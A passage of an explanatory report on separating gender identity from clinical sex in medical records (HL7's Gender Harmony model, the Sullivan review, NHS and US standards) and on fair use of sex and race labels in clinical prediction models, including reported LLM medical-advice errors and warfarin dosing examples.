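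Models can also give undue weight to other details. In the same study, GPT-4o recommended an electrocardiogram for a healthy basketball player partly because he was interested in cardiology. Depending on the model, reviewers judged 43% to 62% of answers inappropriate when the question mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47% to 65% when it didn't. The models were unreliable either way, but reviewers saw more severe bias in answers that involved these identities.

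In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are consistent in judging when a patient's gender is relevant. They told each model to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender, and gave it 117 cases from a medical journal's quiz. For each case, they asked it to choose a diagnosis and state whether the patient's gender was relevant to that diagnosis. In a separate prompt, they asked whether gender was necessary.

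Changing the imaginary doctor's gender rarely affected whether the diagnosis was right. GPT-4.1 was consistent in 97% of cases, and every model was consistent in more than 90%. Judgements of relevance varied more. GPT-4.1 gave the same judgement for all three doctors in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, in 59%.

Some answers were contradictory. Anything necessary for a diagnosis must also be relevant to it, but when GPT-4.1 played a doctor of unspecified gender, it called the patient's gender relevant in 20% of infectious disease cases and necessary in 40%. Each specialty had few cases, so the gap may come from only one or two of them. Liu and colleagues also didn't check which judgements were medically correct, so even consistent answers could be wrong.

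### When a relevant label leads to the wrong conclusion

In Chang and colleagues' study, a transgender man asked whether testosterone would make him infertile. Gemini 1.5 Flash replied that testosterone would suppress his sperm production and suggested freezing sperm before starting. A transgender man usually has ovaries, so he would need advice about eggs. The model seems to have inferred his anatomy from the word "man".

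Telling a model to ignore transgender identity would not prevent this mistake, because the model would give an answer suited to a man who isn't transgender. A flip test alone wouldn't reveal the problem either. The answers for a transgender man and another man should differ, so someone has to check whether they differ in the right way.

Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite kind of mistake when asked whether eGFR is accurate for a transgender man. It wrote that phalloplasty, surgery to construct a penis, could affect the result's accuracy. The reviewers pointed out that the operation has no direct effect on eGFR; whether he takes testosterone matters more.

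Some models in the study also produced arguments for using race in eGFR. Omiye and colleagues had found similar arguments in 2023, and they treat the claim that Black people have more muscle as false. The evidence on muscle is more mixed than that, but it doesn't justify recommending an equation that has been replaced.

### Are newer models better?

These studies tested old models. Chang and colleagues used versions from May 2024. Tsintsiper and colleagues published in February 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o mini from July 2024 and a version of Claude from February 2025. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about the models that doctors and patients use in December 2026, but it is still worth testing those models for the same kinds of error.

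There are some signs of improvement. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that when researchers put Omiye's questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, its answers on lung capacity contained no inappropriate race-based content, though some of the other problems remained.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, excluding diseases that mainly affect one sex. Each case had eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. The models received either a written description of the scans or the scans themselves.

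The researchers conclude that the models showed racial and sex bias, but their results don't support this. They made 216 comparisons between racial groups and found 10 statistically significant differences. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 11. They also made what should be 72 comparisons between the sexes and found 4 significant differences, where chance would produce between 3 and 4. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, because they didn't want to miss possible biases.

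With written descriptions, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis 80.5% to 82.3% of the time across all combinations of race, sex and prompt. This is good evidence against a large difference in accuracy on such cases. It doesn't rule out the other errors, such as advising a transgender man to freeze sperm, because every case stated the patient's race and sex, and the researchers scored only the diagnosis.

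## How can a medical record separate identity from clinical sex?

The transgender woman whose kidney function seemed to drop overnight had a single entry in her record for both her identity and clinical purposes. In 2019 the standards body HL7 founded the Gender Harmony Project to separate the two in medical records.

The project's model passed its first ballot in January 2021 with 201 votes in favour, 29 against and 9 abstentions, according to *Will clinical standards not be part of the choir?* (Baker, Compton and colleagues, 2022). In September 2023, HL7 published a guide to building the model into existing software (HL7, 2023). Hospitals and software companies do not have to follow the guide.

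### Five elements

The model replaces one field with five elements.

| Element | Who supplies it | What it is for | What it is not for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | The patient, when asked | Recording how the patient identifies | Choosing a formula or reference range |
| Sex Parameter for Clinical Use | A clinician, or software working from clinical evidence | Telling a laboratory or clinic which sex-specific settings to apply | Addressing the patient or guessing their identity |
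| Recorded sex or gender | Whoever issued a document or filled in an older field | Preserving what an identity card, insurer or old record states | Standing in for either of the two elements above |
| Name to use | Usually the patient | Speaking and writing to the patient | Establishing the patient's legal name |
| Pronouns | The patient | Conversation, clinical notes and written instructions | Inferring anatomy |

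HL7 states the limit on recorded sex or gender explicitly. The other limits follow from its definitions.

In the model, old data go under "recorded sex or gender". A hospital may have a field called "sex" in which some clerks entered sex and others entered gender, and nobody can now tell which entries are which. The hospital can pass such an entry on with a description of its source, including who issued the document and what the original field was called. A reader who finds an "X" from a driving licence can then look up what "X" meant in the place that issued the licence.

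The Sex Parameter for Clinical Use has four permitted values: male-typical, female-typical, specified and unknown. "Specified" means that neither typical setting is safe to assume. HL7 advises anyone who receives that value to read the attached comments and test results, discuss the options with the patient, or do something that is safe for both sexes. Each entry can also have dates and a link to supporting evidence, such as a hormone test.

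The right value for the parameter differs between tests and changes over time, so a clinician can attach it to a single test or order. Suppose a transgender man who has just started testosterone needs a scan, and the machine won't start until someone selects M or F. His body has hardly changed, so the value for that order should be female-typical. A year later, the value for a haemoglobin test should be male-typical. The record can also hold a general value for the patient, which applies unless an order has its own.

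The parameter is also useful for patients who are not transgender. Polycystic ovary syndrome can give a woman hormone levels that a laboratory might reject as invalid, but with a note on the order, the laboratory knows to expect them.

### One patient, three systems

Daniel, an invented patient, is a 35-year-old transgender man who has taken testosterone for two years and still has a cervix. His gender identity is "man", his name to use is Daniel and his pronouns are he and him. The model stores the "female" on his birth certificate as a recorded sex. His general clinical parameter is "specified".

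His doctor orders a creatinine test to check his kidneys. Evidence conflicts on which version of the kidney equation suits people on testosterone, so the doctor sets the parameter on the order to "specified" and adds a comment asking for both results. The laboratory uses these instructions, not his gender identity or birth certificate. His creatinine is 1.1 milligrams per decilitre, which gives an eGFR of 90 with the male constants of the 2021 equation and 67 with the female ones. Both are above 60, so the doctor doesn't need to choose between them for a drug that requires an eGFR of at least 60.

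If a laboratory's software accepts only M or F, HL7 leaves each site to write its own rule for converting "specified" to one of those letters. The laboratory then receives only the letter, without the warning that "specified" conveys.

The cervical screening programme needs to know whether Daniel has a cervix. If his record lists his organs, the programme checks that list and invites him. If it doesn't, the programme uses his general parameter. The value "specified" means the programme should not exclude him as it would a typical man, so the safe course is to contact him and ask whether he has a cervix. A programme that used only an administrative gender of "male" would never contact him.

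The program that prints the invitation reads his "name to use", and his pronouns if the text needs them. The model has no element for "Mr" or "Miss" because HL7 left titles to other projects. A hospital that wants to print a title has to store it elsewhere, preferably where no formula will read it the way TUI's weight calculation did.

### Organ inventories

An organ inventory lists the relevant organs a patient has. HL7 describes such details as ideal for many clinical decisions and suggests using the clinical parameter when they are missing.

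The inventory is better than any sex field for screening because it lists the organs a patient has. It would stop a cervical screening programme from inviting a woman whose surgeon has removed her cervix, and would show a doctor that a transgender woman has a prostate. It also prevents some wrong inferences from other entries. For example, a record of a hysterectomy doesn't show whether a patient needs cervical screening, because surgeons sometimes leave the cervix in place. But an inventory doesn't record muscle mass or current hormone levels, so it wouldn't help with Daniel's kidney test.

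Inventories are often incomplete because patients may decline to give the details or be unconscious, and busy clinicians may forget to ask. An inventory can also be lost when a patient moves to a hospital whose software has no field for it. A simpler option is to ask one question, such as "Does the patient have a prostate?", when a doctor orders a test. This collects only what the test requires, though the next doctor may have to ask again.

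### Does the model reduce errors?

There is good evidence that using a single field for both identity and clinical sex causes problems. In *Enhancing Person-Centered Care Through Inclusive Standards Development*, Posnack (2021), writing as a US health-technology official, lists missed screening notices, wrong reference ranges, and insurance claims denied because the hospital and the insurer had different entries for the same patient.

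There is much less evidence that five elements fix these problems. No published study seems to have compared error rates before and after a hospital adopted the model. Screening rates would be an obvious measure, but they depend on more than record systems. Ayala de la Peña, Martínez-Ramos and colleagues (2025) report in *Oncological needs in transgender patients* that transgender people have lower rates of breast and cervical screening. They attribute this partly to how programmes send invitations and partly to discrimination and other barriers to care. Their example is Italy, where people can be excluded from screening after legally changing gender. They write that invitations there are based on sex at birth, but a legal change could exclude someone only if it also changed the sex listed in the register.

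Recording identity and clinical sex separately adds work, because someone has to ask the new questions, enter the answers and keep them up to date. The new fields may still stay mostly empty, as in the Ontario records, where 0.8% of patients had a documented gender identity. If the clinical parameter is usually blank, software will go back to reading the old gender field.

Recording identity and clinical sex separately also creates duplication. A laboratory may receive the same fact either as a clinical parameter or as the answer to a question on the order form, so its software has to check both places. American insurers also keep their own entry for a member's sex. HL7 says that when this differs from the hospital's entry, the hospital may need two linked records for one person, and more if the patient has several insurers with conflicting entries.

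The model also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who sees "female" at birth beside a gender identity of "man" can infer that the patient is transgender. HL7 calls privacy vitally important but left it outside the scope of the guide. According to its technical advice, if a hospital stores gender identity with the name and address, some systems can't hide it from staff who need the address. Storing it as a separate observation lets the hospital restrict access, but then every program that legitimately needs it must get an extra permission.

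### Who has adopted it?

Standards bodies have adopted parts of the model, but that doesn't show how many hospitals fill in the fields. HL7 Australia's *AU Core Implementation Guide* requires software to treat the old administrative gender field as a recorded sex or gender. The Welsh Government (2025) presented a draft with separate fields for sex at birth, gender identity, administrative gender, legal sex and pronouns, but none for a clinical parameter.

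The United States was moving towards the model until 2025. ONC, the federal office for health technology, publishes the United States Core Data for Interoperability, a list of data that record systems should be able to exchange. In 2022 ONC renamed the element "Sex (Assigned at Birth)" as "Sex", after the Gender Harmony Project and others pointed out that hospitals used the element for several different things. According to WEDI's *Health Equity Data and Health Data Exchange Fact Sheet*, version 5 of the list added name to use, pronouns and the Sex Parameter for Clinical Use.

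In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which told federal agencies to recognise only two sexes and to treat them as unchangeable. To comply, ONC published *USCDI Version 3.1* (2025) in June, which removed gender identity and sexual orientation and limited "Sex" to female and male. Version 3 matters more than later versions because federal certification rules require it (ONC, *Draft United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7*, 2026). The requirement was due to move from version 1 to version 3 in January 2026, so ONC removed gender identity about six months before certified systems would have had to be able to exchange it.

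Version 3 did not include the clinical parameter, so certified systems have to exchange one sex element with two values. ONC defines that element only as "Documentation of a specific instance of sex." Under this definition, the entry could come from a birth record, an insurance card or a medical examination. HL7's *US Core Individual Sex*, the technical specification for the element, describes it as a value documented in a particular context, so it is a recorded sex under the Gender Harmony model. A laboratory that receives "F" can't tell from that letter which kidney equation suits the patient.

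ONC published *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* in July 2026, and since 29 August developers have been able to upgrade certified products to version 6 voluntarily, according to an ONC (2026) bulletin. Hospitals can still record gender identity, and HL7's international standard still includes it, but version 3.1 of ONC's list gives American software companies less reason to support it.

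### The Sullivan review

In Britain, the most prominent case for a different approach is the Social Research Institute's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, usually called the Sullivan review. The government commissioned it in 2024 from Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, and it came out in March 2025. It argues that public bodies should record biological sex at birth by default and ask about gender identity in a separate question.

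Its account of the NHS shows how one field came to mean two things. Midwives in England record a newborn's observed sex. When the baby registers with a general practitioner (GP), the main record instead gets a field called "Person Stated Gender", held in a national database, the Personal Demographics Service. At least one widely used record system displays that field under the label "sex". Screening programmes use the field to decide whom to invite, and laboratories use it to interpret results.

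A patient can ask a GP to change the entry without legal or medical evidence, and the NHS then normally issues a new NHS number and starts a new record. According to the review, patients can then miss screening they need or be invited to screening they don't need, and laboratories can misread or reject their samples. Medical history can also get lost. GP staff are supposed to print the old notes, remove the previous name and number, and upload a copy to the new record, but the new record may not include notes from other services.

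The review considers the risk greatest for children. A paediatrician and safeguarding expert told the review about a case that another paediatrician had brought for advice. When a baby was a few weeks old, the mother asked a GP to change the baby's gender marker and NHS number, and the GP agreed. The child later had behavioural difficulties at primary school, and the paediatrician handling the case struggled to get social services involved.

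In Scotland, the ninth digit of the patient number is odd for men and even for women, and screening programmes use the number to recall patients. Health officials and transgender representatives agreed on a workaround that sends updates to the screening systems without labelling the patient as transgender, but it covers only people who changed their number after 14 June 2015.

These are serious faults, although the review's account of patient safety relies on mechanisms and individual cases, not on a count of patients harmed.

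### What the two sides share

Some groups that support transgender patients give similar warnings about the NHS system. GenderKit's advice page, *What is updating NHS records?*, warns that patients who change their marker may stop being invited to screening they still need. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, warns that patients given a new NHS number risk losing vital records.

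The Sullivan review and HL7 both reject a field that mixes sex with gender identity, and both call for forms of address to be stored separately from sex. The review recommends that services use a person's preferred name and title, and that they collect data on transgender identity as well as sex. It also acknowledges that hormone treatment may change how someone responds to drugs.

Recommendations differ on which sex entry should be the default. Sullivan prefers sex at birth for all purposes because it doesn't change over time or between countries. HL7 treats sex at birth as one kind of recorded sex and cautions that it may not describe an adult's body. Baker and colleagues compare the HL7 model with a report by a US National Academies panel. The panel recommended routinely collecting current gender and never collecting sex without it, which is nearly the opposite of Sullivan's default.

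They also differ over people whose sex traits vary from the usual pattern. Sullivan opposes an extra category for these people, arguing that they have a sex and make up only 0.018% of births. The National Academies give a figure of up to 1.7% because they use a much broader definition. HL7's "specified" partly avoids this dispute because it prompts a laboratory to look closer without assigning the patient to a third sex.

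In Daniel's case, each approach suits a different task. A permanent entry for sex at birth would get him invited to screening even if nobody had filled in an organ inventory. That is a strong argument for using it in a national programme that writes to millions of people, because the information costs little to collect and midwives record it for nearly everyone born in the country. But the same entry would give him the wrong reference range for haemoglobin.

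Sex at birth is a good first guess about whether a patient has a cervix or a prostate, but a historical sex marker can't be the sole basis for clinical decisions. The campaign group TransActual makes the second point in *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* (2026), but overstates the problem by objecting that the marker doesn't show whether a patient needs cervical or prostate screening.

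The two designs are technically compatible, because HL7's model can permanently store sex at birth as a recorded sex and still attach a different clinical parameter to a blood test. The harder disagreements are about who may see the birth entry and whether patients can change the marker that staff see first.

### The NHS after the changes

On 20 March 2025 the health secretary suspended NHS number changes for under-18s, and a week later NHS England's *Sullivan review* (2025), a letter to health professionals, confirmed that changes to their gender markers had stopped too. According to PCSE's *Gender reassignment*, the guidance for GP practices, adults can still change their marker and can choose to keep their NHS number, though NHS England is reviewing the process. Ministers have also said that GPs can change a patient's name and add their pronouns as free text without changing the marker.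 This helps anyone who reads the notes, but software that prints letters may not find the pronouns.

In April 2026 the NHS revised its *Core Information Standard*, which sets out the information that services should share about a patient. The revision removed the old "sex" and "gender" items and made "sex at birth (observed)" mandatory. Administrative gender stays for now as a read-only item. Gender identity and pronouns have their own fields, but staff should fill them in only if the patient wants this and a clinician considers it appropriate. None of the new items is equivalent to HL7's clinical parameter. PRSB, the body that develops British record standards, describes the arrangement as interim in *Sex and gender data items for sharing* (2026) and expects to replace it after NHS England's review.

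The revised Core Information Standard makes biological sex a mandatory item for systems that follow the standard, but the national database still holds administrative gender. Six months before the revision, the health minister Merron (2025), in *Medical Records*, told Parliament that the Core Information Standard was not itself a formal information standard. The Christian Institute's *NHS embeds biological sex in core data* goes further than this evidence in reporting that recording biological sex on NHS patient records is now mandatory.

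The NHS safety file for the new version lists "Mis-interpretation of sex" as a hazard, along with accidental disclosure that a patient is transgender. Earlier NHS guidance suggested keeping gender in the administrative part of a record and sex at birth in a clinical part that only medical staff could open. *NHS “single-sex” Guidance* (2026), a statement by the transgender support organisation Gendered Intelligence, reports that in October 2026 NHS England advised hospitals to place patients on wards by sex at birth, with exceptions for clinical need. This makes the separation harder to arrange, because staff who allocate beds now also have a reason to look at sex at birth.

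It is also unclear where the mandatory entry will come from for people already registered. The NHS implementation guidance names the Personal Demographics Service as the source for demographic details, but patients have been able to change the gender field there. Someone will have to search old maternity records or ask patients. If software suppliers instead copy administrative gender into the new field, it will be filled in but wrong for many of the transgender patients whose screening and test results it is supposed to protect.

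## How can a prediction model use a label only where it helps?

Developers of a prediction model have to decide which fields the model should use, even when a hospital stores gender identity, sex at birth and a clinical parameter separately. They can replace a label with a measurement, leave it out of the model and use it only for audits, use it only for the groups it helps, block some of the ways it affects the result, or let patients decide whether to supply it. These methods need different data and fail in different ways.

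### Replacing the label with a measurement

Researchers have tried replacing race with genetic tests when dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. Too little warfarin allows clots and too much causes bleeding, so doctors choose a starting dose and adjust it after testing how slowly the patient's blood clots. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) describes two dosing formulas that an international consortium built using data on 4,043 patients. One uses only clinical variables, and the other adds two genes. VKORC1 affects how sensitive a patient is to warfarin, and CYP2C9 affects how fast the liver breaks it down.

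Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) print the genetic version in the supplement to a dosing guideline. For a patient who takes no interacting drugs, it is:

√(weekly dose in mg) = 5.6044 − 0.2614 × age in decades + 0.0087 × height in cm + 0.0128 × weight in kg − VKORC1 term − CYP2C9 term − race term

The race term is 0.2760 for Black patients, 0.1092 for Asian patients, 0.1032 if race is missing or mixed, and zero for white patients. For a white man of 60 who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and has the versions of both genes that call for the highest dose, the right-hand side is 6.539, and squaring it gives a dose of 42.8 mg a week. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

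| Change to his record | Weekly dose |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 mg |
| Race: Black | 39.2 mg |
| Race: Asian | 41.3 mg |
| Race: missing or mixed | 41.4 mg |
| VKORC1: two copies of the sensitive variant | 23.4 mg |
| Takes amiodarone, a heart drug that interacts with warfarin | 35.9 mg |

The VKORC1 result can nearly halve the dose, while race changes it by at most 8%. Race also poorly predicts which variant of the gene a patient has. *Pharmacogenomics Guided-Personalization of Warfarin and Tamoxifen* cites a study in which 87% of Chinese participants carried a common VKORC1 variant, compared with 65% of Malay and 12% of Indian participants. A form that offers only "Asian" puts all three groups together. The categories hardly fit Qatar's population. *A population study of clinically actionable genetic variation affecting drug response* ran the formula on Qatari data and had to enter everyone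 outside the South Asian and African subgroups as "missing or mixed".

Keeping the genes but deleting the race term may not be safe, because the formula recognises only two reduced-activity variants of CYP2C9, \*2 and \*3. Johnson and colleagues list four others that also lower the required dose and are most common in people of African ancestry. The race term probably stands in partly for these four. Without the race term, a Black patient's dose in the example would rise by 9%, whether or not he carried one of the missing variants.

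COAG, a large American trial, showed the danger of an incomplete replacement. It tested patients only for \*2 and \*3, and Black patients dosed by their genes spent less time in the safe range than Black patients dosed by clinical facts. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* reports that, according to later analysis, ignoring the other variants had led to significant overdosing of Black patients. *An Introductory Tutorial on Cardiovascular Pharmacogenetics for Healthcare Providers* summarises two other trials that found better outcomes with genetic dosing. It adds that the 2017 guideline includes a further variant, rs12777823, which Johnson and colleagues associate with lower doses in African Americans.

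Race is a crude substitute for these variants too. Another variant, in the CALU gene, raises the required warfarin dose by 14.5% and is much more common in African Americans than in white people. Some Black patients therefore need more warfarin than average and others need less, but the race term lowers the dose for all of them.

Developers can test whether a measurement can replace a label by fitting the model twice, once with the measurement alone and once with both, and comparing the errors in each group among patients not used for fitting. If the label no longer helps, as with race in the cystatin C formula for kidney function, they can drop it. If it still helps, the measurement may be noisy or the model may lack another variable, which need not be biological. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted hospital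 deaths among Black patients better once its developers added facts such as income, education and location. The paper also warns that inaccurate new variables can add noise.

### Leaving the label out and auditing by group

Developers can also remove the label from the inputs and use it only to compare the finished model's errors between groups. But other variables may carry the same information, as medical images can. In the earlier example, the average outcome Y was 20 in group A and 16 in group B. Suppose a model has only each patient's district, and 90% of group A live in the north while 90% of group B live in the south. The model predicts 19.6 for northerners and 16.4 for southerners, so its average predictions for A and B still differ by 2.56, compared with 4 if it used the label. Its predictions for the 10% of group B who live in the north are 3.6 too high on average, an error that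 including the label would remove.

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of whether patients would stay in treatment for opioid addiction. It compared false positive rates, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom a model wrongly flags. In the model that ranked patients best, the rate was 57% for Black patients and 30% for white patients when race was an input. Without race, the rates were 47% and 32%, and the C statistic, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, fell only from 0.689 to 0.688. Omitting race narrowed the gap in false positives, but an audit was still necessary to find the gap that remained.

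Some developers omit race without publishing such an audit. Coots and colleagues discuss a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than white women. Its developers replaced it with a version that doesn't use race and is about as accurate overall. They didn't report accuracy for each racial group, so readers can't tell which women now get better estimates.

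An audit has to examine errors at the cut-off doctors will use. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested 117 chest X-ray models and found that false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups at one hospital, but the C statistic did not differ significantly in any model.

A model can have unequal error rates without being wrong. In the lung cancer data that Coots and colleagues analysed, screening everyone with a risk above 2% missed 44% of the Hispanic people with cancer and 10% of the Black people, because more of the Hispanic patients had a low estimated risk. Equalising these rates would require a different threshold for each group, which is also the drawback of equalising screening rates. An audit should therefore also check whether a predicted risk of 2% means about 2 cases per 100 people in every group.

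Developers can also use race during training without making it an input to the finished model. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes heart failure models built from about 104,000 hospital stays. The researchers excluded race from the inputs but used it to augment the training data and evaluate the results. Were and colleagues caution that poorly generated synthetic patient records can increase differences in performance.

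### Checking that every group gains

Developers who keep a label usually check whether it improves accuracy overall, which can hide harm to one group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for the fair use of a label. Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h among patients in group g. Let h₀ be a model trained without the label, h_g the model with the label when it reads the patient's true group, and h_g′ the same model when it reads another group, g′. For every group g and every other group g′:

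1. R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀)
2. R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′)

The first condition, *rationality*, means that no group would do better with a model that ignored the label. The second, *envy-freeness*, means that no group would get more accurate predictions by claiming to be another group. Developers can check both by training only one extra model, as long as each group has enough patients with known outcomes.

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate a violation with 101 invented patients. A simple model adds points for age and for sex, then predicts who is ill.

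| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors with age and sex | Errors without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 24 | 50 |

Without age and sex, the most accurate model predicts that everyone is healthy. Adding them halves the total errors, but makes every prediction for young women wrong. The model adds separate points for being young and for being female, so it can't represent that young women are healthy. They would get more accurate predictions from the model without labels, or by telling the labelled model that they were older men, so both conditions fail. A model that accounted for the combination of age and sex would make no errors.

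In real patient data, adding labels can also reduce the overall error while increasing it for some groups. In data on 1,152 people tested for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models on six clinical datasets. The standard method, logistic regression with a separate term for each label, left at least one group significantly worse off on at least four of the six. Training a separate model for each group sometimes helped and sometimes made other groups worse off, because small groups provide little training data.

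They also studied 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex to a model that predicted death reduced the error rate by 8.1 percentage points for white men but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The rate fell by 3.5 points for Black women, which satisfies the first condition, but the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than a coin toss. A model trained only on Black women reduced their error rate by about 33 points. The conditions can show that a label does harm, but a model that meets them may still be too inaccurate to use.

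Small groups make the conditions hard to check. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate how many patients a test needs before it could reliably detect that a label helps every group. For yes-or-no predictions with *k* two-valued labels, a minimum gain of ε in accuracy and a tolerated error probability of *v*, each group needs at least:

m = ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

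With one label and a 25% chance of error, the formula gives about 11,000 patients per group for a gain of one percentage point and about 440 for a gain of five points. It assumes the least favourable data, so a particular hospital may need fewer patients, but it suggests that many published claims about small groups are unreliable.

In one of their examples, a model predicted whether 13,337 intensive care patients would stay more than three days. Adding age and race seemed to improve accuracy overall but reduce it by 2.2 percentage points for younger non-white patients. The researchers had set the minimum gain at 0.2 points, and at that threshold no test could guarantee less than a 40% chance of error. They suggest that developers in that position would probably keep the model without the labels. This is sensible when collecting a label costs money or compromises privacy, but less clearly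 right when the hospital already has the label and omitting it could also do harm.

### Separating permitted from forbidden effects

Fair-use conditions compare error rates without asking how a label affects a prediction. Causal methods try to distinguish the routes. *Counterfactual fairness*, which *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) attributes to Kusner and colleagues, requires a prediction to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. If A is the label, X the person's other data and Ŷ the prediction, then for every possible prediction y:

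P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscripts show which group the calculation assigns to the person. The modeller uses the real data to infer the person's background characteristics, changes the label, and then recalculates everything the label affects. Changing the person's sex in the model therefore also changes variables such as hormone levels, which editing the sex field alone would not do.

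Suppose a laboratory wants to predict a person's normal haemoglobin, H, in grams per litre. In this invented model, S is 1 for male and 0 for female, T is testosterone, and U is how far a person's testosterone is from the average for their sex:

T = 1 + 14S + U

H = 130 + 1.5T + 4S

A man with average testosterone has a testosterone level (T) of 15 and a predicted haemoglobin (H) of 156.5. If the modeller changes his sex to female throughout, T falls to 1 and H to 131.5. This difference of 25 in H violates counterfactual fairness. The model could still use U alone, but it would predict the same haemoglobin for the average man and the average woman, so its predictions would be useless as a reference range.

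*Path-specific* methods let the modeller keep part of the effect of sex. Here, the permitted path runs from sex to testosterone to haemoglobin, and the forbidden path runs directly from the sex label to the prediction. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) describes how to separate them. Changing the man's S to female while holding T at its actual value of 15 lowers H to 152.5, so the forbidden effect is 4. Keeping his label male but changing T to the value it would have had if he were female lowers H to 135.5, so the permitted effect is 21. A model that removed only the forbidden effect would use the same constant for everyone and add 1.5 for each unit of testosterone, so a transgender man with a testosterone level of 15 would get the same prediction as any other man with that level.

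This works only if the equations are right. The "direct" effect is whatever doesn't pass through a variable that the modeller measured. If iron lost through menstruation explains the 4, the path treated as forbidden is physiological, and the modeller should measure menstruation rather than remove its effect. The estimate for testosterone could also be wrong. A chronic illness that lowers both testosterone and haemoglobin would make the hormone look more important than it is, and ordinary hospital data often can't reveal such a cause.

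When the data can't determine a single answer, researchers can calculate the range of answers consistent with the data and their assumptions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for a score that predicts reoffending. If the range for the forbidden effect included both zero and a large number, an auditor would have to collect more data or defend a stronger assumption. Effects are also harder to estimate when they pass through several intermediate variables. According to *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025), much earlier work handled only one such variable, although newer methods can handle several.

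Someone also has to choose which paths to permit. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes an analysis in which minority patients had a higher risk of death because of worse chronic health, more severe illness and more urgent admissions. A doctor deciding who needs intensive care should take all three into account. A regulator asking whether a health system treats groups fairly might object that urgent admissions result from poor access to earlier care. The same equations can serve both purposes with different permitted paths. Applying this method to race also requires treating race as a cause, and some researchers dispute that this is possible.

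### Letting patients decide

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting patients choose whether to give a model their personal information. The aim is that patients who withhold a label get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model trained without it, while patients who supply it can expect more accurate ones. The system shows patients the expected gain for their group before they choose, and doesn't request labels that bring no reliable gain.

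In the example with 101 patients, young women would opt out and the other groups could use the labelled model, so there would be no errors. The simplest alternative is to let patients leave the field blank and have software guess the missing value, but this meets neither guarantee. Even a correct guess would give young women the labelled model's wrong prediction, and an incorrect guess could make predictions worse for others. In one of Joren and colleagues' heart datasets, a wrong guess could raise the error rate by up to 4.6 percentage points.

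Researchers tested three designs on six clinical datasets. The simplest lets patients supply either all their labels or none. On lung cancer data from 120,641 patients, age and sex gave no reliable benefit, so this design used neither for any patient. Its error rate was 19.5%, compared with 19.6% for a standard model that required both. More flexible designs let patients supply only some labels and choose from several underlying models. On the sleep apnoea data, one of these reduced the error rate from 29.1% to 24.1%. Most of that improvement came from having several models, since the simplest design reduced the error rate only to 28.9%. In one heart dataset, one group still did worse with the flexible designs than with a model that ignored the labels.

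The experiments simulated patients' choices, so they don't show whether real patients would understand a message about expected gains. Even if a group gains on average, a particular member may be worse off. If many people opt out, the hospital loses data it needs for retraining and audits, and those who remain may not be typical. Joren and colleagues suggest asking separately for permission to use a label to check or improve the model. Withholding a label would also have little effect if the hospital's software copied it from an old record.

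### What a flip test can check

Each of the five changes in the warfarin table is a flip test, because one entry changes and the rest of the record stays the same. Developers can run flip tests without knowing any patient's outcome, which makes them easier than testing the second fair-use condition. For that, developers do the same calculation and then check which prediction was more accurate.

Whether the output should change depends on why the entry changed. If a coder replaces a diagnosis code with a better-paid code for the same illness, the prediction should stay the same because the patient's condition hasn't changed. If a nurse corrects the record to show that a patient takes amiodarone, the warfarin dose should fall, and a model whose output stayed the same would recommend a dangerously high dose.

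The same edit should sometimes change a patient's estimate and sometimes leave it the same. When the hospital changed the transgender woman's entry from male to female, her estimated kidney function should have stayed the same. But if a clerk had entered "male" by mistake for a woman who has never taken hormones, correcting the entry should change her estimate. If the two women's other data are the same, the model receives identical inputs for both before and after the edit, so it can't respond correctly to both. It needs a second field for the clinical facts, such as HL7's Sex Parameter for Clinical Use.

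A flip test can also miss indirect uses of a label. The model given only each patient's district would pass every flip test for group membership, because group is not one of its inputs, yet its average predictions for the two groups would still differ by 2.56. Flipping a label can also create an impossible patient, such as a man with a positive pregnancy test, and the model's output for such a record is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

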